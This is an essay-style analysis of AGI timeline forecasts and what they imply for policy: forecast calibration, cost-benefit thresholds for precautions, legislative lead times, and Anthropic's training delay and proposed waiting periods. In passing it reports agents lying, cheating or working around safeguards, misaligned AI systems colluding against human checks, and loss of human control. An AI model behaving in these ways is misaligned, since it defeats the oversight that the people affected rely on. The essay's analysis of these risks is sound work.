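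Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself, since good forecasters respond to evidence. But probability theory limits how they should expect to change. Let p be someone's current probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date. If they have already used everything they know, then

expected value of p later = p now.

Forecasters who expect to raise a probability later should raise it now, so their revisions should not run predictably in one direction. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If moves in each direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be about 3%. This suggests that he was slow to absorb the evidence in those years, though he then twice moved his median to a later date. Zvi makes the same criticism of the November 2026 revisions, many of which he thinks people should have made months earlier.

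The same rule limits how often large jumps should happen. A probability of 10% should later rise to 50% at most one time in five, because otherwise its average later value would exceed 10%. In December 2025 Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. Eleven months later he thought Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone, would likely arrive during 2027, so his probability for AC must have risen a lot. One such jump could be bad luck. The group also decided in August 2026 to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, which can move dates earlier even if beliefs about AI stay the same.

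The group's model shows the clearest sign of overconfidence. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred three months later. Someone who had been 80% confident in the model, and who thought such an acceleration had a 30% chance if the model was wrong, should now be only about 35% confident in it.

But the group inferred the acceleration from METR's report, so the estimate may have been wrong rather than the model. Anthropic's redactions make this hard for outsiders to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that the debate needs much more and better concrete evidence.

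A modest change in probability can also move the median date a lot. Drawing straight lines between Metaculus's published dates puts the forecast chance of AGI by January 2032 at 50% in December 2024, 55% in early 2025, 42% in October 2025 and 55% by mid-2026. Even when the median date moved by more than three years, the probability changed by only about 13 points.

If a forecaster uses evidence well, the squared changes in their probability should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a starting probability of 50%, that limit is 0.25. Metaculus's squared changes add up to about 0.04, so they aren't a sign of overreaction. They do show that a median date is imprecise. Ordinary news can move it by three years, so the difference between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2033 means very little.

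### Can one good year predict the next twenty?

In the 2022 tournament, the organizers had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust, but that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks. Among the AI Digest's forecasters, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. This makes sense if the two groups agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean for AGI.

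Small errors also grow with time. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI's time horizon doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every five. After a year, their forecasts would differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is easy to miss because METR can't measure the horizon precisely. After twenty years, they would differ by a factor of about 4,000. Over that long, new methods, wars and laws could also matter more than either forecaster's original trend.

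Cotra's 2020 model estimated how much computing an AI that could transform the world would need and when someone could afford it, and gave a median of 2050. A later review by Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing but far too low on how quickly methods improve. Cotra had assumed 30% a year, mostly on the basis of one study of an easy task, while the true rate was about 200%. This error compounds from a factor of 2.3 after one year to a factor of 65 after five. Cotra had named the rate of improvement as the least certain input, and by 2022 had moved the median to 2040.

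Hadshar (2023) points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that nobody has yet tested superforecasters' accuracy over decades. In the 2022 forecasting tournament (XPT), their median date for an AI that could pass a hard Turing test, answer expert questions, program well and quickly learn a difficult Atari game was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100. An arrival before 2035 would fall outside the superforecasters' range.

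The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the question. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to cheaply replace human labor, or to transform society to a similar degree, would exist by 2070. Some of the difference arises because this milestone is harder to reach, but Hadshar also finds that people answered inconsistently. About 26% of superforecasters gave at least even odds of AGI by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

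The tournament's next large set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have done only slightly better, having given that outcome 99% against the experts' 91%, and both groups' forecasts for later decades will remain almost untested.

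## Should governments wait until forecasters agree?

A government might reasonably want experts to agree on when AGI will arrive before it does anything expensive, but how much agreement it needs depends on what it is considering. 80,000 Hours argues that if 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to do nothing. Most people would get off, and they would lose only an afternoon. A worried minority of 30% might not be enough to justify grounding every plane in the world for five years.

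### The decision threshold

Suppose that if AGI arrives within three years and nobody has prepared for it, the average loss will be L, counting the good outcomes as well as the bad ones. A precaution costs C and removes a share e of that loss. If p is the probability that AGI arrives within the three years, the precaution prevents an expected loss of p × e × L. It is worth taking if

p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (eL).

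The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose the loss L is 100 units and each precaution would halve it, so eL is 50. Three forecasters put the chance of AGI arriving within three years at 5%, 20% and 50%. The table shows what each forecaster should recommend.

| Cost (C) | Threshold | Forecaster who says 5% | Forecaster who says 20% | Forecaster who says 50% |
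|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Act | Act | Act |
| 5 | 10% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| 15 | 30% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| 30 | 60% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

Although the highest probability is ten times the lowest, all three forecasters agree on whether to take the cheapest precaution and whether to take the most expensive one. Their disagreement matters only when a precaution's threshold falls between their probabilities, as the 10% and 30% thresholds do. A government therefore has to decide separately for each precaution whether to wait for agreement.

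A government that trusts the three forecasters equally should use their average, 25%, because the expected benefit is proportional to p. Using the average can justify a precaution that most of the forecasters would advise against. For example, a precaution that costs 11 units is worth taking if p is above 22%. Two of the three forecasts are below that threshold, but the average is above it.

The value of settling the disagreement can be calculated from the same numbers. For the precaution that costs 15 units, the average forecast of 25% is below the threshold, so the government does nothing. If it could learn which forecaster was right, there would be a one-in-three chance that the answer was 50%, in which case it would act and gain 0.5 × 50 − 15 = 10 units. Knowing who is right is therefore worth 10 / 3, or about 3.3 units. For the precaution that costs 1 unit, this knowledge is worth nothing,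 because the government should act whichever forecaster is right.

People who agree on p can still disagree about what to do, because the threshold also depends on e and L. Someone who expects AGI to do a tenth as much damage has a threshold ten times as high. This matters in practice because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about AI's effects on the economy than about how fast it will improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, adds that a government official and a venture capitalist with identical forecasts may weigh security against innovation differently.

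Some precautions are useful even if AGI doesn't arrive. If a precaution brings a benefit of B either way, its threshold falls to (C − B) / (eL). When B is larger than C, the threshold is below zero, and the government should act even if it thinks AGI is impossible.

### Why the median date is the wrong input

The formula does not use a forecaster's median, the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50%. Two people could both give 2040 as their median, one with a 1% chance of AGI before 2030 and the other with a 20% chance. They would disagree about any precaution with a threshold of 10%. Conversely, people with medians of 2032 and 2050 should recommend the same thing if they assign the same probability to AGI arriving in the next few years.

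Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, well above a threshold of 2%, even though the survey's headline date of 2047 makes the problem seem like one for a later government.

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, explicitly bases his policy argument on the early part of his forecast. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November interview, he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. His median is therefore later than that, but he still wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving,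 and the American companies could then no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

How much of the early part matters depends on how long the precaution takes to set up. Let F(t) be the chance that AGI arrives within t years. If a measure takes d years to prepare, starting today does nothing about AGI that arrives sooner than that. Putting off the start by w years leaves people unprotected in one additional period, and the chance that AGI arrives in that period is

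F(d + w) − F(d).

Scott Alexander's forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2034. A measure that takes two years to prepare would be ready at the end of 2028 if work starts in January 2027, or at the end of 2031 if work starts three years later. If the probability is spread evenly between Alexander's two dates, AGI has about an 11% chance of arriving between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. The expected protection lost to the delay is that 11% multiplied by eL, so it depends on the chance of arrival in those three years, not directly on the median date.

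### When waiting pays

A precaution can pass its threshold and still be worth postponing, because the government may learn something in the meantime. Suppose it waits a year. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives during that year, and s the chance that the year's evidence rules AGI out for the rest of the period, so the government never has to pay. If AGI does arrive during the wait, assume that the government pays for the precaution anyway, too late for it to help. Then waiting saves s × C on average and loses h × e × L, so it pays if

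s × C > h × e × L.

If each of the three forecasters spreads the risk evenly over the three years, their average chance of AGI in the first year is about 10%. Waiting that year therefore adds an expected loss of about 0.1 × 50 = 5 units. This is more than waiting could save on a precaution that costs 1 unit, however good the evidence. The average forecast of 25% also justifies a precaution that costs 10 units, and waiting is better in that case only if there is more than a 50% chance that the evidence will show the precaution is unnecessary.

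A year's evidence is unlikely to be that reassuring. A year without AGI hardly discredits forecasters who thought it probably wouldn't arrive that soon, and an apparent slowdown can mislead them, as it did in 2025. A government that had dropped its precautions late that year would have had to restart them within months. Strong evidence that AGI is *near* seems easier to get, as METR's report on Anthropic showed, but governments may have little time left to prepare once they have it.

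*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* goes further and calls waiting for consensus "not viable", because the disagreement may last until events settle it. It compares AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like September 11, events that defense planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely they are. The comparison supports making plans, which is cheap, but gives much less support to expensive measures, since a country with a war plan doesn't mobilize its army whenever someone estimates a 20% risk of war.

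Waiting also makes more sense if people can repair the harm later. A government can compensate workers a year after they lose their jobs to AI, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that labor policy respond to job losses as they appear, though it warns that benefit systems and retraining programs take years to build. Nobody can take back stolen model weights or the design of a dangerous pathogen, so the report recommends basing security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines.

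Acting too early can also do permanent harm. Compliance costs favor large companies over startups, and limits on open models could leave a few companies in control of the most powerful AI. Repealing the law later might not bring back the smaller competitors. Restrictions could also prevent people from using AI to defend computer systems. Nobody can count the research that people never did because of a rule. If a rule delays a medical treatment by five years, repealing it won't help the patients who died in the meantime. C should include these losses.

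Much of the case for waiting therefore rests on whether a clear warning will come while there is still time to respond. Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss this in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan expects defenses to keep up if people use increasingly capable AI to strengthen them step by step. Cotra doubts this because powerful AI systems that don't share human goals might cooperate with one another, so people couldn't rely on some of them to keep the others in check. When Cotra asks, Narayanan agrees that he is also assuming a clear warning sign would come before it was too late. Waiting is often sensible if that assumption is right, but if it is wrong, the evidence a government is waiting for could arrive at the same time as the harm.

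### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

This all assumes that p is a useful estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the most thorough argument against using such numbers, begins by arguing that a probability alone should not persuade a government. If someone announced an 80% chance of an alien landing within ten years, a government would ask for the evidence.

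Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and think that all three fail for the risk that AI causes human extinction. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to AI-caused extinction has ever happened. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, though nobody has observed one hitting Earth, because physics relates them to the thousands of small ones that people have observed. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave a chance too small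 to see on the published graph.

A good track record doesn't show whom to trust about very rare events, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But their forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below 1%, and even there their scores are nearly the same. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster has the better Brier score.

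They also argue that a liberal democracy can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who loses access to an open AI model deserves a better explanation than an estimate that the forecaster can't justify. Officials may also not know how to interpret such estimates. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

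This argument is about extinction and doesn't directly apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones and that success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others. If they believed a forecast that AGI was very likely before 2040, they would even favor treating a safe transition to it as a global priority. They rejected the one they discuss, a 96% forecast from Metaculus, because its test for AGI consisted of university exams, which are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

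Their statistical point is also much weaker for probabilities of 5% or more. Suppose each event in a series of unrelated events has a true chance of 20%, and one forecaster says 20% every time while another says 50%. After about 20 events, there is a 95% chance that the first forecaster has the better Brier score, compared with a trillion events in their example. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, makes the related argument that forecasts create accountability because they show who has consistently been right about AI progress. That works for forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but not for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because that will happen only once.

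But disagreement about the risk of extinction still affects the threshold, because L depends on that risk. Suppose most of the loss from AGI comes from a catastrophe that would do damage D, and that q is the chance of this catastrophe if AGI arrives. Then L ≈ q × D, and the threshold is C / (e × q × D). If a precaution has a threshold of 2% for someone who puts q at 10%, its threshold is 20% for someone who puts q at 1%. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would not settle their disagreement about q.

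### Tiny probabilities and false alarms

If L is large enough, the formula seems to justify almost any program. A program that costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of a $1,000 trillion loss has a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Counting the lives of future generations could make the loss a thousand times larger and lower the threshold to 1 in 100 million. No forecaster can tell such probabilities apart, so the decision would depend entirely on the size of L. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people can defend any amount of spending on safety by pointing to an unlikely but possible catastrophe.

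One answer to the comparison with Pascal's wager is that the chance of AGI within a few years is not tiny. Even Erdil, a skeptic, sees a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The comparison applies only to people who think AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon or almost certain to be harmless.

The other answer is that e can be negative. Suppose a restriction on AI development has a 30% chance of reducing the loss by a tenth and a 25% chance of increasing it by a tenth, perhaps because less careful developers take the lead. On average, it would reduce the loss by only 0.5%, and a small change in either estimate could make it harmful on average. A larger L would increase the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI development probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, no value of L could justify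 the restrictions on safety grounds.

The first reader to comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if the risks are too uncertain to estimate, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase them. The commenter accepted their advice to choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable rule for bans, but it has little bearing on measures that restrict nobody, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems.

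Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. A government that acts on a 5% chance should expect 19 out of 20 precautions to be unnecessary. The formula counts the wasted money but not the loss of trust. If people ignore the next warning after earlier false alarms, e falls, and halving e doubles the threshold. Warnings about AI are especially vulnerable to this, given the field's history of premature forecasts. Officials can reduce the damage by announcing the probability along with the precaution, so that the public knows from the start that the danger will probably not materialize.

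### Cotra's reply

Cotra worries far more about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but accepts much of their argument. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, where a judge excludes rumors about a defendant even when they contain real information, because a system that admitted them would be easy to abuse. Scientists likewise insist on peer review and reproducible results, which keeps out some true claims along with many false ones. Cotra expects that if policymakers relaxed these standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good rules for AI.

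These conservative scientific standards take a long time to meet, though, and Cotra concludes that they have "a serious chance of getting us killed". Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's estimate, scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus. In AI, the subject of a study can change before the study is finished. METR ran a randomized trial of early-2025 AI tools and found that they seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI.

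Cotra proposes keeping the standards of evidence and producing evidence faster. Ten or fifteen years ago, people were still debating whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet. Researchers can now study real agents, including thousands of public examples of them lying, cheating or working around safeguards. Cotra thinks there is a chance of a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards before it is too late, but she doesn't give a probability, which is the number that matters most. If the chance is high, it makes sense to put off the most expensive measures and spend heavily on research. If it's low, governments will have to decide without a consensus, whatever their standards of evidence are.

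The earlier calculation supports at least paying for the research. When the precaution cost 15 units, learning which of the three forecasters was right was worth 3.3, so a government should be willing to pay up to 3.3 units for good evidence, and it could do so without accepting anyone's forecast.

Courts also offer a way to handle the objection about legitimacy, because they require different levels of proof for different decisions. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but police can get a search warrant with much less. A government could similarly require strong scientific evidence before it bans something, and accept weaker evidence before it asks a company for information.

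### Agreement on action without agreement on dates

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, but their probabilities fall on the same side of some thresholds for action. In a November 2026 discussion, Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion would more likely than not produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at around 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan for how AI might transform the world. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a safe outcome will require a global treaty.

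Erdil sees urgency even though his median for full automation is 2040, because of his 20% estimate. Making a plan and avoiding needless hostility take little effort, so they are probably justified at probabilities well below 20%.

Kokotajlo thinks that people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The two men also disagree about L. They argued over how well powerful AI would treat people, and how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. Their positions therefore don't show that the threshold for a pause lies between 20% and 50%. If Kokotajlo's threshold is 30% and Erdil expects a third of the loss that Kokotajlo does, Erdil's threshold is 90%, and he would oppose a pause even if he adopted Kokotajlo's dates.

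They may disagree about e as well. Patel advertised the episode with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, a pause would achieve more later, once the danger was more obvious. A government might also be able to sustain only one long pause, and an early one would use up its best opportunity. This is a better reason to wait than disagreement among forecasters, but it depends on the assumption that the danger will become obvious before the explosion.

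A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, is weaker evidence that people can agree on action. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from CFR members and people at partner institutes abroad, collected from April to June 2026. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older, so the respondents don't represent foreign policy experts worldwide. The published results also contain no dates for AGI.

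The respondents were divided over who will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. About 46% expected only two or three actors, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle of the scale. More than 80% still expected countries' rules for AI to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with the technology.

Experts can agree that governments are falling behind and still disagree about what governments should do. A plurality of the experts thought that a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding international agreement. If only a few developers in those two countries can build advanced AI, such a deal could cover nearly all of the danger. If dozens of groups around the world can, it would cover much less. The experts' disagreement about how many groups will be able to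 build advanced AI therefore does affect which measures are worth taking.

In Brandt and Segal's survey, more than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident or a binding treaty would make the world's rules more coherent if it happened, and only 9% expected an accident to have a minimal effect. CFR's summary makes the stronger claim that more than 70% see a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change, which the full results do not support. If the respondents are right, a government that waits for forecasters to agree may in practice be waiting for an accident. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether people can recover from the first serious one.

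## What should policy do differently if AGI is months away and not years?

A precaution helps only if it takes effect before the danger arrives, so a government has to compare how long each measure takes with how much time the government may have. As of December 2026, members of the AI Futures Project have median dates for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) between May and November 2027, which leaves 5 to 11 months. Metaculus's median for general AI, November 2030, leaves almost four years. The forecast from LEAP's experts leaves more than two decades, even if we count only to their headline year of 2050.

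### How long does each measure take?

Companies can act fastest because they need nobody's permission. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in the fall of 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. Astra's testers then told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers and researchers.

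The executive branch can act nearly as fast. The White House paused an AI deployment in June, according to *AI #173*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump, but it is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

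Laws take longer, mostly because of the time needed to pass them. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and further from the two-thirds majorities needed in both chambers to override a veto. AP notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

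Three major bills on advanced AI were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast a company's models improve.

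Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the act became law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Even if the act became law in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, 8 to 14 months after the AI Futures Project's medians for SAR.

Congress can set shorter deadlines. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch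 Bill* (2026). If it is, the rules would be due by early April 2027, before the earliest SAR median.

International rules take much longer. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed, in November 2026, to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. A deal between only the United States and China could be quicker, but neither has started to negotiate one on terms close to those that advocates of a pause want. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research on AI's risks and how to reduce them could also easily take decades to mature.

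The table sorts measures by how long they would probably take from December 2026. The times for laws assume that Congress passes them soon.

| Time needed | Measures | Ready for SAR in 2027? | Ready for AGI in November 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Company pauses, limits on using new models for research, executive orders | Yes | Yes |
| Months | Better security, disclosure of how companies use their chips, incident reports, emergency shutdown powers | Mostly | Yes |
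| One and a half to several years | A working regulator, licensing, government evaluators, safety standards | No | Probably |
| A decade or more | Broad treaties, reform of education, taxes and welfare | No | No |

The measures that governments can adopt fastest also tend to be the weakest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that audits and tests will achieve much unless a bad result has consequences, and says that companies haven't given outside evaluators all the access they promised.

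### What is worth starting anyway?

A measure that would miss a 2027 deadline can still be worth starting, because the forecast of AGI in 2027 may be wrong. If the measure is useless once AGI exists, the expected value of starting it now is its value if ready in time, multiplied by the chance that AGI does not arrive first.

If a regulator opens in July 2028, someone who shares the AI Futures Project's short timeline might put F, the chance that AGI arrives first, at 60%. A straight line between Metaculus's published dates gives about 28%. Spreading the LEAP experts' 20% chance by 2039 evenly over the years gives about 3%. If the regulator is worth V when it opens before AGI and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 0.40V, 0.72V or 0.97V. People whose AGI dates are decades apart should therefore value it within a factor of 2.5 of one another.

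The forecasters should disagree much more about a pause in early 2027. If a pause helps only when AGI would otherwise arrive before July 2028, its value is proportional to F, which is 20 times as high for the first forecaster as for the last. A timeline of months is therefore a strong reason to add fast measures but a weak reason to abandon slow ones. The calculation also understates the value of slow measures, since a regulator that opens a few months after SAR could still limit what companies do with it.

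Some measures are useful on any timeline. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include only measures with low costs or clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research. They recommend that the government hire people who understand this research, learn more about what companies are doing, and help develop technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they say their preferred way to slow it will be impossible without preparation now.

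Disclosure of computing use could help whether AGI is months or decades away. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. If AGI is months away, competitors could use the figures to verify that a company has slowed down. If it is decades away, the public would still learn what companies use their chips for, and lawmakers could later reuse a system that already works.

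### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, or how well the model's behavior fits human values and intentions. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

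As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate, which comes from the AI Futures Model, is slightly too low.

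Six weeks shrinks to a few days because the delay stops one training run and not the research. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, so the training run will start in January with better methods than it would have used in November. What the company loses is the new model's help with research during those weeks. A simplified calculation shows the size of this loss. If the new model would speed up research by a fraction g compared with the current one, going without it for w days costs about

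w × g

days of progress. With w at 42 days, a loss of two to three days corresponds to a g of 5–7%.

A waiting period causes more delay if it applies to every new model, because each model then starts helping with research later, which delays the next one. The wait also slows research more as AI takes over more of the work, because progress then depends more on how much better the newest model is than the one before it. The table compares the project's estimates.

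| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| Companies use at most 15% of their computing to make AI more capable | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

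The last row is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean for a cap that starts in January 2027. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing on such research, so it would have to cut that share by about three-quarters. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) explains that a cap slows progress immediately, while waiting periods have more of their effect later. If SAR is less than a year away, the cap has a clear advantage.

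Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to forecast superintelligence. They found that a 60-day waiting period would delay it by 126 days, about a third of a year, and a 14-day period by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

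All these estimates depend on one model, so their agreement doesn't make them more reliable. The model also didn't predict the acceleration that the group inferred in November. But the basic argument that research continues during the delay doesn't depend on the model's details.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is substantial commercially, since Anthropic could lose a large part of its lead if its better product arrives six weeks late. But the delay postpones dangerous AI by only days, so a company that delays this way risks much of its lead for little extra time.

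The six weeks could still make AI safer if Anthropic uses them well. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Making a model harder to steal reduces the risk even if the model arrives on almost the same date.

Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that the company moved the date, since a false statement in a securities filing carries legal risk. It also sees the earlier disclosure as a sign that the November announcement was partly public relations. Anthropic also decides for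 itself which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait.

A law could make waiting periods easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a new model's weights to begin the waiting period. Until the period ended, the company could use the model only for safety testing. The required wait would initially be 10 days and could rise to 90.

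### Pause, race or defend?

People who think AGI may be months away disagree about what policy should do. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development if a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is coming in 2027. They argue that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and that China could probably steal the instructions for training it. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If talks failed because China was determined to race, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

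If AGI is months away, a pause is more urgent, but there is less time to negotiate one. Under the project's "Plan A", the United States and China would stop frontier research together for a couple of years, which Semafor's *View* compares to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. A domestic slowdown could give the slower measures more time. If a 15% cap delayed the intelligence explosion by a year, SAR would arrive between about May and November 2028, around when most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect.

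Some of the support for slowing down doesn't depend on a date. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Those tools would be useful even if nobody needed them for years. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently because they think people couldn't control it. That argument is equally strong no matter when superintelligence might arrive.

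A pause could also last much longer if countries controlled the supply of chips. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, proposes that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. It argues that such a pause could last a decade or more, because only one company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But companies would keep their existing chips until the new ones replaced them, so this plan alone would do little about SAR in 2027.

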